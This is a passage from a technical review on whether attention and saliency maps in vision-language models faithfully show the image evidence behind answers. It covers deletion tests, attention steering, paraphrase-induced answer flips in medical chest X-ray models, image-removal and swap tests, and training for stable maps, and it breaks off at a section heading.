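The two papers use the word "sink" differently, so this doesn't contradict Song and Yoo. Song and Yoo call a token a sink if it stays bright across prompts for one image, while Zhou and colleagues call a position a sink if it stays bright across images. If a sign in a photograph stays bright in the map for every question, it could be a sink under the first definition but not the second.

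Maps of this kind overlap heavily even when the questions differ, so paraphrases would have to overlap even more to show that the map had stayed on the evidence for a particular answer. On Gemma, an overlap of 0.87 between two paraphrases would be no higher than the overlap between two unrelated questions, so only values between 0.87 and 1 could show this.

The maps may change more than the overlap suggests, though. The top quarter of a photograph could easily include both the menu board and the clock, so the brightest point could move from one to the other without changing the overlap. All three layers also lie in the lower half of InternVL's 36, so the average may leave out the layers where the question has the most effect. Finally, questions with different answers can still depend on the same part of the image. The answers to "What brand is the beer?" and "How strong is the beer?" may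 both be on the same label.

### What the two answers depended on

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much each answer depended on different parts of the image. They divided the image into 16 blocks and prevented the model from attending to one block at a time. The score for block $u$ is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer:

$$\Delta(u) = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{all blocks}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{all blocks except } u)$$

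The score is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if blocking a region halves the probability of the correct answer, and zero if the probability stays the same. The pixels don't change, so the test avoids the strange pictures that masking creates. But like ordinary masking, it can miss redundant information.

For the two questions about a photograph, these maps had a correlation of only 0.086 (95% interval −0.028 to 0.203). Noise in the measurement could be enough to explain this low value, because the maps correlated at just 0.117 even when Zhou and colleagues gave both models the *same* question about the same photograph. They explicitly do not conclude from the low correlation and the overlap of 0.87 that the answers depended on different places while attention stayed where it was.

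They also ran this analysis on 34 images from a single text-reading task, after finishing the study they had planned in advance. The result might differ for questions that clearly need separate regions, such as two questions about different pages of a document.

The planned part of the study, with 72 images, gives firmer evidence on attention itself. Attention correlated with $\Delta$ at 0.113 for Gemma and 0.120 for InternVL, after adjustment for each block's position and amount of texture. Both intervals exclude zero, but correlations this small account for about 1% of the variation between blocks. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because noise in $\Delta$ lowers the correlation.

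Attention did much better as a guide to what the model could lose.

| Accuracy on TextVQA | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All blocks available | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Without the 8 least-attended blocks | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Without 8 random blocks | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Attention can be useful for discarding half the image even if it is a poor guide to which individual blocks matter. For example, a map that highlights all the text in a photograph would separate signs and labels from sky and pavement, which is most of what is needed for eviction, but it would be bad at picking out the one word that answers the question.

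Zhou and colleagues used text-recognition boxes to find the blocks that contained the answer, then checked how often different scores ranked such a block above another block. Attention did so 73% of the time for Gemma and 80% for InternVL. Counting the edges in each block, without using the question, did so 71% of the time. A map that is bright on the right object may therefore succeed mostly because of what the picture looks like.

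### Deleting the marked region

A more direct way to test faithfulness is to remove the region that a map marks and ask the question again. *AnswerMap* builds its map from yes/no questions about single rows and columns of the image. It uses a test of this kind, along with a second test, to support its method and compare it with others.

The first test measures whether the map agrees with the model's answer. The model receives a description, such as a truck with a particular number on it, and points to the matching object. A faithful map should have a high value at that point. The score is the probability that the map ranks the cell containing the point above a random cell, so 0.5 is chance. The main version uses 800 descriptions of objects in photographs.

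The second test is deletion. For every question the model answered correctly, the parts of the picture under the eight highest-valued cells of an 8-by-8 map are turned grey, which covers 12.5% of the picture, and the model answers again. The score is the share of answers that change. The baseline is the same measure with a random region of equal size turned grey. This test used 400 questions from TextVQA and 800 from GQA.

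Both tests ran on Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Map | Agreement with the model's own point | TextVQA answers changed by deletion | GQA answers changed by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted relevancy | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
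| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On TextVQA, deleting the region marked by rollout changed 9.5% of answers, compared with 8.2% for a random region. With 400 questions, that difference could easily be chance. Deleting the region marked by raw attention changed about twice as many answers as deleting a random one. On GQA, deleting the regions marked by each of the three attention maps changed slightly fewer answers than deleting a random region, so the marked regions mattered no more than any others.

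*AnswerMap* attributes this to attention sinks, and reports that the centre of the best-layer attention map hardly moved when the description changed. On average, that centre was 19.3% of the image diagonal away from the model's own point, slightly worse than the 18.9% from always guessing the middle of the picture. Such a map would probably score as very stable on a paraphrase test, even though on GQA the region it marks matters no more than a random one.

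The rollout result may also affect the evidence from reframing, because Fan and colleagues used rollout to measure the drop in box attention. They corrected rollout for token order and used an earlier Qwen model, so the weakness may not carry over. If it does, a change in their maps doesn't necessarily mean that the answers depended on something different.

### How far to trust the deletion test

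The people who ran these comparisons were testing their own method, and the agreement test favours it. The row-and-column questions and the request to point are both about where the described object is, so similar replies are not surprising. The test measures whether a map locates the described object, but an answer can depend on something else, such as the road that helps a classifier recognise a car.

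Attention may be better than the 4B model's results in the table suggest. The "best" layer scored lower for agreement than the last layer, so it must have been chosen by another measure, apparently how closely the map's centre followed the model's point. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the best attention layer scored 0.634 for agreement and was the strongest of the competing maps.

*AnswerMap*'s lead over occlusion is also small, at less than one percentage point in the deletion test on the three other models. Its practical advantage is needing far fewer runs of the model. The deletion results support masking methods as a group much more clearly than they support *AnswerMap* in particular. This makes sense because a deletion test measures roughly what occlusion measures to make its map.

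Like all masking, deletion creates images unlike ordinary photographs, such as a street sign with a grey block in the middle, so the model may react to the damage as well as to the missing evidence. Blurring the region instead of greying it gave almost the same results on TextVQA, with 54.0% for *AnswerMap*, 49.0% for occlusion and 9.5% for rollout. The colour grey is therefore not the cause, but a blurred patch is also unnatural, so the model may still be reacting to the damage.

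The damage itself seems to matter. Some answers stayed the same even after the whole image was removed, so the model could produce them from the question alone. Deleting only the region marked by *AnswerMap* still changed 22.0% of these answers, compared with 2.4% for a random region. A model with no picture might correctly guess the most common brand of cola, but misread the remaining letters if half the logo is left. Its answer would then change because the picture was damaged, even though it hadn't needed the deleted region.

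An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. If the same word appears on two signs, deleting one may not change the answer, even if the model originally read the word from that sign.

A map that passes these tests may still change when the question is reworded. *AnswerMap* doesn't test rewordings, and a new wording would change all 16 of the yes/no questions behind its map. Small shifts in the probabilities of the answers to those questions could change the map even if the model's answer still depended on the same part of the image.

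### Better results for attention

Attention maps have passed a deletion test in at least one case. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model that uses attention to select image regions as it reasons. On V\*, where the target is usually small, the model answered 83.8% of questions correctly. Masking random regions lowered its accuracy to 77.7%, while masking the regions with the most attention lowered it to 36.5%, roughly the level of guessing.

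That is a far larger effect than raw attention had in the tests on Qwen3-VL-4B. The authors were again testing their own model, whose attention is used specifically to find the region for the next step, unlike a general attention layer. The two results therefore don't conflict, but a single verdict on "attention" would be too broad. Target size also matters, because if the evidence is a small object and the map covers it, masking the map removes everything the model needs.

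In ordinary VLMs, attention can matter to the answer without showing whether the answer is right. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* and found almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated attention was and whether the answer was correct. Masking the top 30% of patches still lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points. Comparing this with the effect of masking a random 30% would show how much of the drop is specific to those patches.

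*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the deep layers of several VLMs focus on small regions containing the evidence, even when the model answers incorrectly. Highlighting those regions improved the models' answers, so the maps contained useful information that the models did not use. This focus on evidence may be compatible with the fixed bright spots that Song and Yoo found in late layers if "deep" includes layers like the twenty-fourth of LLaVA-1.5, where attention responded most to the prompt.

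A map can highlight the relevant evidence even when the model's answer is wrong, and that answer may have come from somewhere else. If the map highlights the correct price but the model gives a different one, a reader can't tell whether the model misread the price or never used it.

Yuan and colleagues compared attention with image regions that people had marked. Their model fills in several missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. They took 307 photographs with captions and chose two phrases from each caption that referred to largely separate regions, such as a person and a car. After hiding two words in each phrase, they let the model predict them and compared the attention maps of the predicted words. With $q_i(u)$ for the share of word $i$'s attention on image token $u$, after removing the even background, the overlap between two words is

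$$o_{ij} = \sum_u \sqrt{q_i(u)\,q_j(u)}$$

Identical maps score 1, and maps with no tokens in common score 0. Maps for words from the same phrase overlapped by 0.148 more than maps for words from different phrases. Over the 510 pairs in which the model predicted both words correctly, attention overlap had a Spearman correlation of 0.484 with the overlap of the marked regions. Attention in this model therefore carries information about which part of the image a word refers to.

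Yuan and colleagues then replaced each photograph with an unrelated one and kept the caption. The difference between the two kinds of pair fell from 0.148 to 0.073. About half of the difference therefore did not depend on what the photograph showed, perhaps because words in the same phrase sit close together and have similar internal vectors. Without this control, the full 0.148 would have looked like evidence of visual grounding.

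The comparison is between different words in one caption, so it doesn't test what happens when a question is reworded. It tests whether attention falls in the expected place, but not whether the prediction depended on that place. It gives good reason to think attention maps carry some meaning, but it is not enough to show that they are faithful.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's output before most current VLMs existed. According to *AnswerMap*, Jain and Wallace (2019) showed in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction in text models. If the weights could have been quite different without changing the answer, it seems odd to present them as the reason for it.

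Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the existence of alternative attention weights only shows that an explanation isn't unique. They also objected that Jain and Wallace constructed these weights separately for each example, which is much easier than finding a trained model that produces them.

Suppose the model reads the red chair's colour from the seat, but could equally have read it from the back. Other attention weights would then give the same answer, and a map that marks the seat would still correctly show where the colour came from. The map would be wrong only if it were taken to show that the model *needed* the seat. Much of the dispute depends on whether an explanation is supposed to show what the model used or what it needed.

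Saliency maps have a similar problem. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (ICML 2026) reports that CLIP heatmaps can change while the prediction stays the same.

Song and Yoo's experiment comes close to repeating Jain and Wallace's test on a VLM, although their aim was to improve answers by steering attention towards relevant regions. At one layer, they added 5 to the attention score of every image token inside a chosen region and subtracted 2 from every image token outside it. This multiplies the ratio of attention inside the region to attention outside it by $e^7$, or about 1,100. A region that had 8% of the attention on the image would end up with 99%.

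They applied this to layer 24 of LLaVA-1.5, the layer where attention depended most on the prompt. When a separate vision model chose the region, accuracy on TextVQA rose from 44.0% to 54.6%. With a random set of tokens instead, accuracy fell only to 43.1%. On GQA, the vision model's region raised accuracy from 57.1% to 62.3%, while the random one lowered it to 57.0%.

The random condition supports Jain and Wallace, because drastically changing one layer's attention had almost no effect on overall accuracy. A map of that layer would have looked completely different but explained little about the answers. Attention clearly has some influence, though, because the guided region added ten points. Both results are possible because other layers can still supply information about the image when one layer attends to the wrong place. Overall accuracy may also have stayed nearly the same because some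 answers became wrong while others became right.

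## What does an unstable map say about reliance on the image?

Suppose a model answers "red" to both "What colour is the chair?" and "Which colour does the chair have?", but the bright area of the map moves from the chair to the table. It is tempting to conclude that the model wasn't really using the chair. That conclusion needs several things to be true:

1. The two questions ask the same thing.
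2. They therefore need the same visual evidence.
3. The map shows the evidence the model used.
4. The map moved by more than noise.
5. So the model did not rely on that evidence consistently.

Each of the first four statements can be false. Even if they are all true, the conclusion applies only to one piece of evidence, not to the whole image. For example, a model that mistakenly relies on the colour of the table is still using the image.

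### How the argument can fail

Reworded questions may differ in meaning more than they seem to. "Is there any sign of fluid?" is a slightly weaker question than "Is there fluid?", because a faint shadow might justify "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Sadanandan and Behzadan group rewordings of this kind under "negation patterns", which had a flip rate of 39.4%, compared with 7% to 10% for other kinds, such as swapping in a synonym. Some of those flips may be reasonable answers to slightly different questions, and a map could reasonably change with them.

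A model can answer two questions with the same meaning from different parts of the image. If the back and seat of a chair are both red, either is enough to identify the colour, so the model might use the back for one wording and the seat for the other. The map should then change, because the model relied on a different region.

Occlusion maps miss this kind of redundancy, but Shapley values handle it better. They come from game theory, and they average the effect of adding a region over every order in which the regions could appear. Let $v$ be 1 if the model can answer from the visible regions and 0 if it can't. For the back of the chair,

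$$\phi_{\text{back}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\text{back}) - v(\text{nothing})\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\text{back and seat}) - v(\text{seat})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The seat also gets one half.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, use Shapley values to measure visual reliance. They calculate a value $\phi_j$ for every image patch and text token, based on its effect on the probability of the model's output, and compare the totals:

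$$\text{image share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}$$

If the model switches from using the back of the chair to using the seat, the map changes but the image share can stay the same. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. In all four models tested, text contributed more than the image on every task. This doesn't mean the models can do without the image. Text should get a large share even from a model that reads the picture perfectly, because without the words "colour" and "chair" the model wouldn't know what to answer.

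The map may also be unfaithful, as rollout maps seemed to be in the deletion tests on Qwen3-VL-4B.

A trivial edit, such as adding "Please" to the question, is a better baseline for noise than rerunning the same input. Raw attention and gradient maps repeat almost exactly on identical input, so any change would count as more than noise. If adding "Please" changes the map as much as a real paraphrase does, the change is just an effect of altering the wording.

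### Attention when answers flip

The study closest to this argument uses chest X-rays. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured the attention of MedGemma-4B, one of Google's medical VLMs, on 200 examples from PadChest, a Spanish dataset in which radiologists drew boxes around some of the findings. Attention inside the box was 8.4% when a paraphrase changed the answer and 14.2% when it didn't. They suggest that the answers flipped because the model wasn't attending properly to the evidence.

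They averaged attention over all heads in layers 10 to 20 of the model's 34, where they expected image and text to mix most. The range is sensible, but averaging so broadly can hide a few heads that keep attending to the finding. They also made only one map per image, so they could compare questions but not see whether a map moved when the wording changed.

The two percentages are hard to interpret because the paper defines them in two ways. The main text describes the share of attention weight inside the box. The appendix instead takes the brightest tenth of the map, $A$, and calculates how much of the box, $B$, it covers:

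$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

Under the appendix's definition, a random map would cover 10% of any box on average. The 8.4% is then slightly below chance and the 14.2% slightly above it, so the model's maps showed little concentration on the finding even when its answers were stable.

Precision was 10.6% for the flips and 29.0% for the stable answers. Dividing precision by coverage gives the size of the box relative to the bright area, which suggests the boxes filled about 13% of the image for the flips and 20% for the stable answers. The estimate is rough because it divides one average by another, but it points to a simpler explanation. Small findings are harder to detect, so the model may favor one answer only slightly, and rewording the question can then change the answer. If the main text's definition is correct, a smaller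 box would also get less attention by default.

The near-tie explanation has some support. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) argue in *Predictive Entropy Links Calibration and Paraphrase Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* that badly calibrated confidence and sensitivity to rephrasing share a common cause, and the title links both to uncertainty in the model's predictions. Comparing wordings of the same question could separate the effect of attention from that of difficulty. If attention on the finding dropped only for the wordings that changed the answer, the size of the box couldn't explain the drop.

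### Taking the image away

A more direct way to measure how much a model relies on the image is to replace the image with a blank one and see whether the answer changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this for 2,499 questions about whether a finding is present, using X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital. They also replaced each X-ray with one from a different patient.

| Model | Questions that flip when reworded | Answers kept with a blank image | Answers changed by another patient's image |
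|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B had the steadiest answers and also kept the most answers without a real image. Sadanandan and Behzadan see this as a sign of a trade-off, in which some models are consistent partly because they rely on the question rather than the image.

The evidence for a general trade-off is weak. CheXagent flipped more often than MedGemma-4B but also kept more of its answers with a blank image, the opposite of what a trade-off predicts. Which MedGemma model flips more often is also unsettled. In the main table of the paper's April 2026 version, which counts each filtered paraphrase separately, the 27B model flips more often than the 4B model.

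The different way of counting could cause such a reversal by itself. Suppose one model changes its answer for one of four paraphrases on 20% of questions, and another changes it for all four on 10% of questions. The first model has the higher flip rate per question but the lower rate per paraphrase (5% against 10%). Filtering could also matter if one model had flipped mostly on paraphrases that weren't equivalent.

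The image helped keep MedGemma-4B's answers consistent. In an appendix test with blank images, its answers flipped on 44.3% of presence questions, more than double its rate with real X-rays. If its consistency came only from the text, removing the image should not have changed the rate. The blank-image rate was 15.2% for MedGemma-27B and 29.3% for CheXagent, which was barely higher than CheXagent's rate with real X-rays. The appendix figures come from a separate breakdown that differs from the main results by up to about two points on the other measures, which is enough to explain CheXagent's small rise but not MedGemma-4B's large one.

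MedGemma-27B was the most accurate of the three models, scoring 74.8% on the questions with verified labels. But a model can score well by learning which findings are common, so we can't tell from its accuracy how much it uses the image.

### Flips that start in the wording

Sadanandan and Behzadan also looked inside MedGemma-4B for the cause of the flips. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in layer 17 responded to the formality of the question. It was strongly active for "Is there evidence of…?" and nearly inactive for "Can you see…?", and the model was generally less likely to answer "yes" when it was active.

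They then took 158 cases in which a paraphrase had flipped the answer and removed the change in this feature. On average, this restored 44.8% of the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores, and it fully reversed 23 of the flips. A flip can therefore have a cause unrelated to which parts of the image the model attends to. The formal wording may just raise the amount of evidence needed for a "yes" answer. If the map also changed, it would be easy to mistake that change for the cause of the flip.

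Switching the feature off for every question lowered the flip rate on MIMIC-CXR from 15.6% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The share of answers that stayed the same with a blank image also fell, from 66.4% to 63.1%, and the share that changed with another patient's image rose from 30.8% to 32.4%. These last two changes are small, but both point towards more reliance on the image. So, at least in this model, flips can be reduced without reducing reliance on the image.

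### Four groups of answers

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, combine the two tests for each question. An answer is consistent if it is the same for the original question and every paraphrase. It is image-reliant if it changes when the image is left out altogether. With $f(x,q)$ for the model's answer to question $q$ about image $x$, and $\varnothing$ for no image, the second condition is

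$$f(x,q) \neq f(\varnothing,q)$$

This gives four groups, with rather dramatic names.

| | Changes without the image | Stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every wording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Changes with the wording | Fragile | Worst |

The study tested five versions of two medical models on 861 questions from PadChest and 98 from MIMIC-CXR, with slightly fewer usable questions for one of the models. The most extreme result was for LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, on PadChest. Its flip rate of 1.5% would, on its own, have made it look like the most reliable model in the study, but 721 of its 732 answers (98.5%) were Dangerous and none were Ideal.

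Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, the flip rate correlated with the Dangerous share at −0.89. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because an answer that flips can't be Dangerous. MedGemma-4B flipped on 81.7% of PadChest questions, so its Dangerous share couldn't exceed 18.3%, regardless of how it used the images.

A fairer comparison uses the share of all answers that stayed the same without the image, whether or not they were consistent under rephrasing. In the published counts, this share has a correlation of −0.83 with the flip rate, so the link isn't only a matter of definition. But much of the correlation comes from two PadChest results, MedGemma-4B's and LLaVA-Rad's. Without them it weakens to −0.49, based on eight points from closely related models.

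Training a model for consistency had mixed effects. On MIMIC-CXR, the strongest version of this training reduced MedGemma-4B's flip rate from 42.9% to 4.1% but raised its Dangerous share from 25.5% to 78.6%. Similar training on LLaVA-Rad, tested on the same dataset, lowered both the flip rate, from 30.8% to 21.8%, and the Dangerous share, from 65.4% to 56.4%. LLaVA-Rad had only 78 usable questions, so its changes could be due to chance, but they don't look like a trade-off between the two measures.

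### Why a surviving answer can still depend on the image

The removal test can label an answer Dangerous even when the model got it from the image. Suppose a model answers every question correctly from the X-ray and says "yes" whenever it gets no image. The correct answer is "yes" for 81% of the PadChest questions, so 81% of the model's answers would stay the same without the image, and the test would label them all Dangerous. On the balanced MIMIC-CXR questions, it would label about half of the answers Dangerous.

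Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge this by calling their measure an upper bound on how much the model relies on text. Their other measurements confirm that the image had some influence on the Dangerous answers. For LLaVA-Rad on PadChest, removing the image almost always shifted the probabilities of "yes" and "no", with an average KL divergence of 0.26, even though the answer rarely changed.

The group names can also mislead in the other direction. For the original MedGemma-4B on PadChest, only 6.2% of the Ideal answers were correct, compared with 96.2% of the Dangerous ones. This is what one would expect from a model that uses the image but misinterprets it, answering "yes" by default and wrongly switching to "no" when given the X-ray.

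Another test swapped each question's X-ray for five random replacements. Depending on the model and dataset, 78–97% of Dangerous answers stayed the same, compared with 26–77% of Ideal answers. The two ranges almost meet, so the removal and swap tests don't always agree about a given answer.

An unchanged answer after a random image swap is also ambiguous, because the correct answer may be the same for both images. For example, if neither patient has a collapsed lung, the answer should be "no" for both X-rays.

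### Swapping in an image with a known answer

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, remove this ambiguity by using two kinds of swap. One replaces the X-ray with another patient's X-ray that has the same label for the finding in question, and the other uses an X-ray with the opposite label. They look only at answers that were correct on the original image. A model that reads the images well should keep its answers in the first case and change them in the second, so their score is

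$$\text{score} = \text{changed by opposite-label swap} - \text{changed by same-label swap}$$

| Model | Changed by same-label swap | Changed by opposite-label swap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4 changed its answers about as often when the new image had the same label as when it had a different one, so the changes had almost nothing to do with the finding. A random swap alone would have suggested that the model used the image a little.

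The image-only classifier receives only features of the X-ray and has a separate output for each finding, so it can't answer from the question's wording. Yet it kept about 40% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label. An unchanged answer after such a swap is therefore weak evidence that a system relies on text. The system may have used the new X-ray but missed the finding, or the label may be wrong, since many of these labels come from written reports.

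The same study shows that the results depend on what replaces the image. When shown a fixed picture of noise or a photograph of a cat, the three VLMs that used the image answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, though Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers with no image, but 48.4% changed when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite label. These figures total more than 100%, so at least an eighth of its correct answers stayed the same without the image but changed with the opposite-label X-ray. A study that only removed the image would have counted those answers as not needing it.

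### When the text also contains the answer

In the earlier example, the model could read the colour from either the back or the seat of a chair. In medicine, the second source of evidence is often text. *Modalens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gave MedGemma-27B an X-ray and the radiologist's written report, then replaced the X-ray with one from a different study, usually of the same patient. Only 4.26% of the answers changed when the model had the report, compared with 20.94% when it didn't.

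A model given a report may therefore attend to the right part of the lung and still take its answer from the text. An attention map doesn't show whether the answer came from the image or the report. If the report determines the answer, it wouldn't be alarming for the map to move when the question is reworded.

Their results also show why studies should record scores as well as answers. They measured how far each swap moved the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". With the report present, this difference moved by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of trials, which changes the odds by a factor of at least 1.6, but the answer changed in only 4.7%. These figures come from a slightly different prompt. Their exact sizes are doubtful because the scores are for the lowercase words "yes" and "no", which the model rarely produces. It is still fairly safe to conclude that an image can influence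 a model without changing its answer.

For some findings, the answers without a report were almost constant. The model's answer was "yes" to nearly every question about support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, so swapping the image could hardly change the answers. An average over many findings hides this, as would an average over questions about chairs, tables and windows.

### Moving the attention back

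All the tests so far change the image. Fan and colleagues instead changed the model's attention to see whether the loss of box attention in yes/no and multiple-choice questions harms the answers.

For each question, they used attention rollout to calculate the ratio of box attention in the open-ended version to box attention in the yes/no version. If the open-ended version had 19% and the yes/no version 12%, the ratio was about 1.6. They then reran the yes/no version, multiplying the attention on the tokens inside the box by this ratio while keeping the total attention on the image the same. In a second experiment, they raised the attention on the whole image without changing how it was distributed across the image.

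| Gain in accuracy, in points | V\*, yes/no | V\*, multiple choice | GQA, either format |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attention on the object | 2.0 | 2.9 | about 1.3 |
| More attention on the whole image | 2.7 | 1.6 | about 0.2 |

The gains on V\* are larger, but the dataset has only about 300 questions, so a gain of 2.0 points is 6 questions and a gain of 2.9 is about 9. If steering corrected 16 answers and spoiled 10, the net gain would be 6, and 26 flips of a fair coin would produce a difference at least that large fairly often. Accuracy on V\* also rose steadily as Fan and colleagues increased the multiplier, which makes pure chance less likely, though every point on that curve comes from the same 300 questions.

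The 1.3-point gain on GQA is better evidence. It amounts to about 130 more correct answers out of 10,000 questions. Even if steering had randomly switched 1,000 answers between right and wrong, the net difference would typically be only about 32. Raising attention on the whole image gained only 0.2 points, which also suggests that on everyday photographs, where the attention goes matters more than how much of it there is.

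These results are compatible with the deletion tests, where rollout maps did so poorly, because the steering experiment never used the rollout map to find the evidence. The boxes came from human annotators, and rollout was used only to set the size of the multiplier. The experiment shows that attention on the right object can affect the answer. Someone reading a map needs to know whether it can find the object the answer depended on, which the experiment didn't test.

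The gains may also arise because multiplying the attention inside a correct box directs the model to the relevant region, which could help with any question. Song and Yoo's gains on TextVQA came from a hint of this kind, without any change of question format. Applying the same multiplier to the open-ended questions would test whether steering repairs damage done by the format. If accuracy on those questions improved just as much, the gain would be a general benefit of a good hint. A box of the same size in the wrong place would be another useful control.

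Fan and colleagues seem to overstate the role of the shift in attention when they call it the principal cause of the lower accuracy and inconsistent answers. Putting the attention back on the object brought a gain of 1.3 points, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 15% or more of its correct open-ended answers on GQA in the other formats. The two measures aren't the same, but the gap leaves plenty of room for other causes. For most questions, moving the attention back apparently made no difference to whether the answer was right. So a map that has moved off the object is, by itself, a poor reason to expect a wrong answer.

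### Combining the answer, the map and an image swap

A map is more informative alongside the model's answers to both wordings and the result of an image swap. In the swap, the researcher tests both wordings on a new image that has a different correct answer, such as a photograph of the same room with a blue chair. If the new image changes the answer for only one wording, the wording has probably changed how much the model relies on the image. People usually try to infer this change in reliance from a moving map, but the swap gives direct evidence of it and doesn't require a map.

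The table below covers the simpler cases, where the swap has the same effect with both wordings. "Moved" means the map moved further than it does for a trivial edit such as adding "Please". The model may misread the new picture, so one swap isn't enough to be confident about a single answer, and the patterns are more reliable for groups of questions.

| Answer after rewording | Map after rewording | Answer after image swap | What the pattern supports |
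|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Changes | The answer depends on the image. The marked region may be the evidence, but only hiding it can confirm that. |
| Same | Same | Stays | The answer may come from the text, or the model may have misread the new picture. The stable map is not evidence of visual reliance. |
| Same | Moved | Changes | The answer depends on the image. Either more than one region is enough to answer, or the map is unfaithful. |
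| Same | Moved | Stays | The answer may not need the image, in which case the map's movement has no bearing on it. |
| Changed | Same | Changes | The model uses the image, but the wording affects how it turns the evidence into an answer. A near-tie is likely. |
| Changed | Same | Stays | The wording probably determines the answer, and the map doesn't show this. |
| Changed | Moved | Changes | This is the best case for inconsistent use of the evidence. Hiding each region under each wording would test it. |
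| Changed | Moved | Stays | The wording probably drives both changes. The map's movement doesn't explain the new answer. |

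## Can models be trained to keep their maps stable, and does it help?

One way to keep maps stable is to penalise unwanted changes in them during training. Researchers have tried this since 2019, at first with poor results and later with modest gains in locating objects and answering questions. The published results don't show whether the steadier maps are also more faithful.

### An early failure

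Shah and colleagues tried training Pythia to keep its maps stable, adding this to the training that had made its answers more consistent. The consistency training uses two networks. The first answers a question about an image, and the second uses the image and that answer to write a new question, which the first must also answer correctly. For example, if the first network answers "red" to "What colour is the chair?", the second might write "What is the colour of this chair?"

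The added attention loss penalized the distance $\lVert \gamma_Q - \gamma_{Q'} \rVert_2$, where $\gamma_Q$ is the attention over the image regions for the original question and $\gamma_{Q'}$ is the attention for the generated one. It lowered accuracy on the validation questions by 1.34 points, which more than cancelled the gain from the rest of the method. That gain was only 0.25 points, from 65.78% to 66.03% for Pythia.

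Shah and colleagues suspect that the training became too hard to optimise because the model already had to answer both questions and generate one of them.

The generated questions are another possible cause. When Pythia trained on all of them without an attention loss, its accuracy fell to 62.08%, so Shah and colleagues added a filter that keeps a generated question if it closely resembles the original or if the model answers it correctly. "What colour is the cushion?" could therefore get through if the cushion and the chair are both red. That does little harm when only the answers have to match, but an attention loss would train the model to produce similar attention maps for the cushion and the chair.

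The paper reports only the drop in accuracy for this experiment, so we can't tell whether the attention became more stable or the answers more consistent.

### Steadier maps as a by-product

*IQ-VQA* measured attention after training but did not use it in training. Three models learned to answer questions whose answers follow from an earlier answer. For example, if a picture has three birds, the models should answer "yes" to "Are there 3 birds?", "no" to "Are there 4 birds?" and "yes" to "Are there any birds?"

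The paper then compares the attention for an original question with that for a rewording and that for an equivalent yes/no question. The table gives the average Euclidean distances in units of 0.0001.

| Model | Rewording, before training | Rewording, after | Yes/no version, before training | Yes/no version, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 15.51 | 13.88 | 31.72 | 26.73 |
| BAN | 5.03 | 3.64 | 8.09 | 5.41 |
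| Pythia | 5.40 | 3.37 | 11.41 | 5.83 |

For reworded questions, the distance fell by 11% for BUTD, 28% for BAN and 38% for Pythia, while accuracy on ordinary questions changed by less than a point.

The table also contains a rare comparison between paraphrasing a question and reframing it as yes/no. Before the training, reframing moved the attention 1.6 to 2.1 times as far as paraphrasing did, though the ratio is approximate because the two columns come from different sets of questions. This supports the guess that a plain paraphrase moves a map less than a change of format does, at least in these older models.

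The reported distances are suspiciously small. BUTD's is 0.00155, the distance you would get by moving 0.11% of the attention from one region to another if the attention weights add up to one. Such small values are hard to reconcile with the published pictures, in which Pythia's attention clearly moves between regions. The calculation may include averaging or squaring that the paper doesn't describe, so the before-and-after comparison is more reliable than the absolute values.

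The training may also have taught the models shortcuts. In the training data, the answer to an "Are there any…?" question of this kind is always "yes", so a model can learn to answer it without using the image. Pythia's score on such questions rose from 76.4% to 97.6%. On human-written implied questions, which include all three kinds, its score rose only from 70.9% to 76.6%. If the models came to rely more on wording, their attention might have become steadier because it had less effect on their answers.

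### Matching the maps of two phrases

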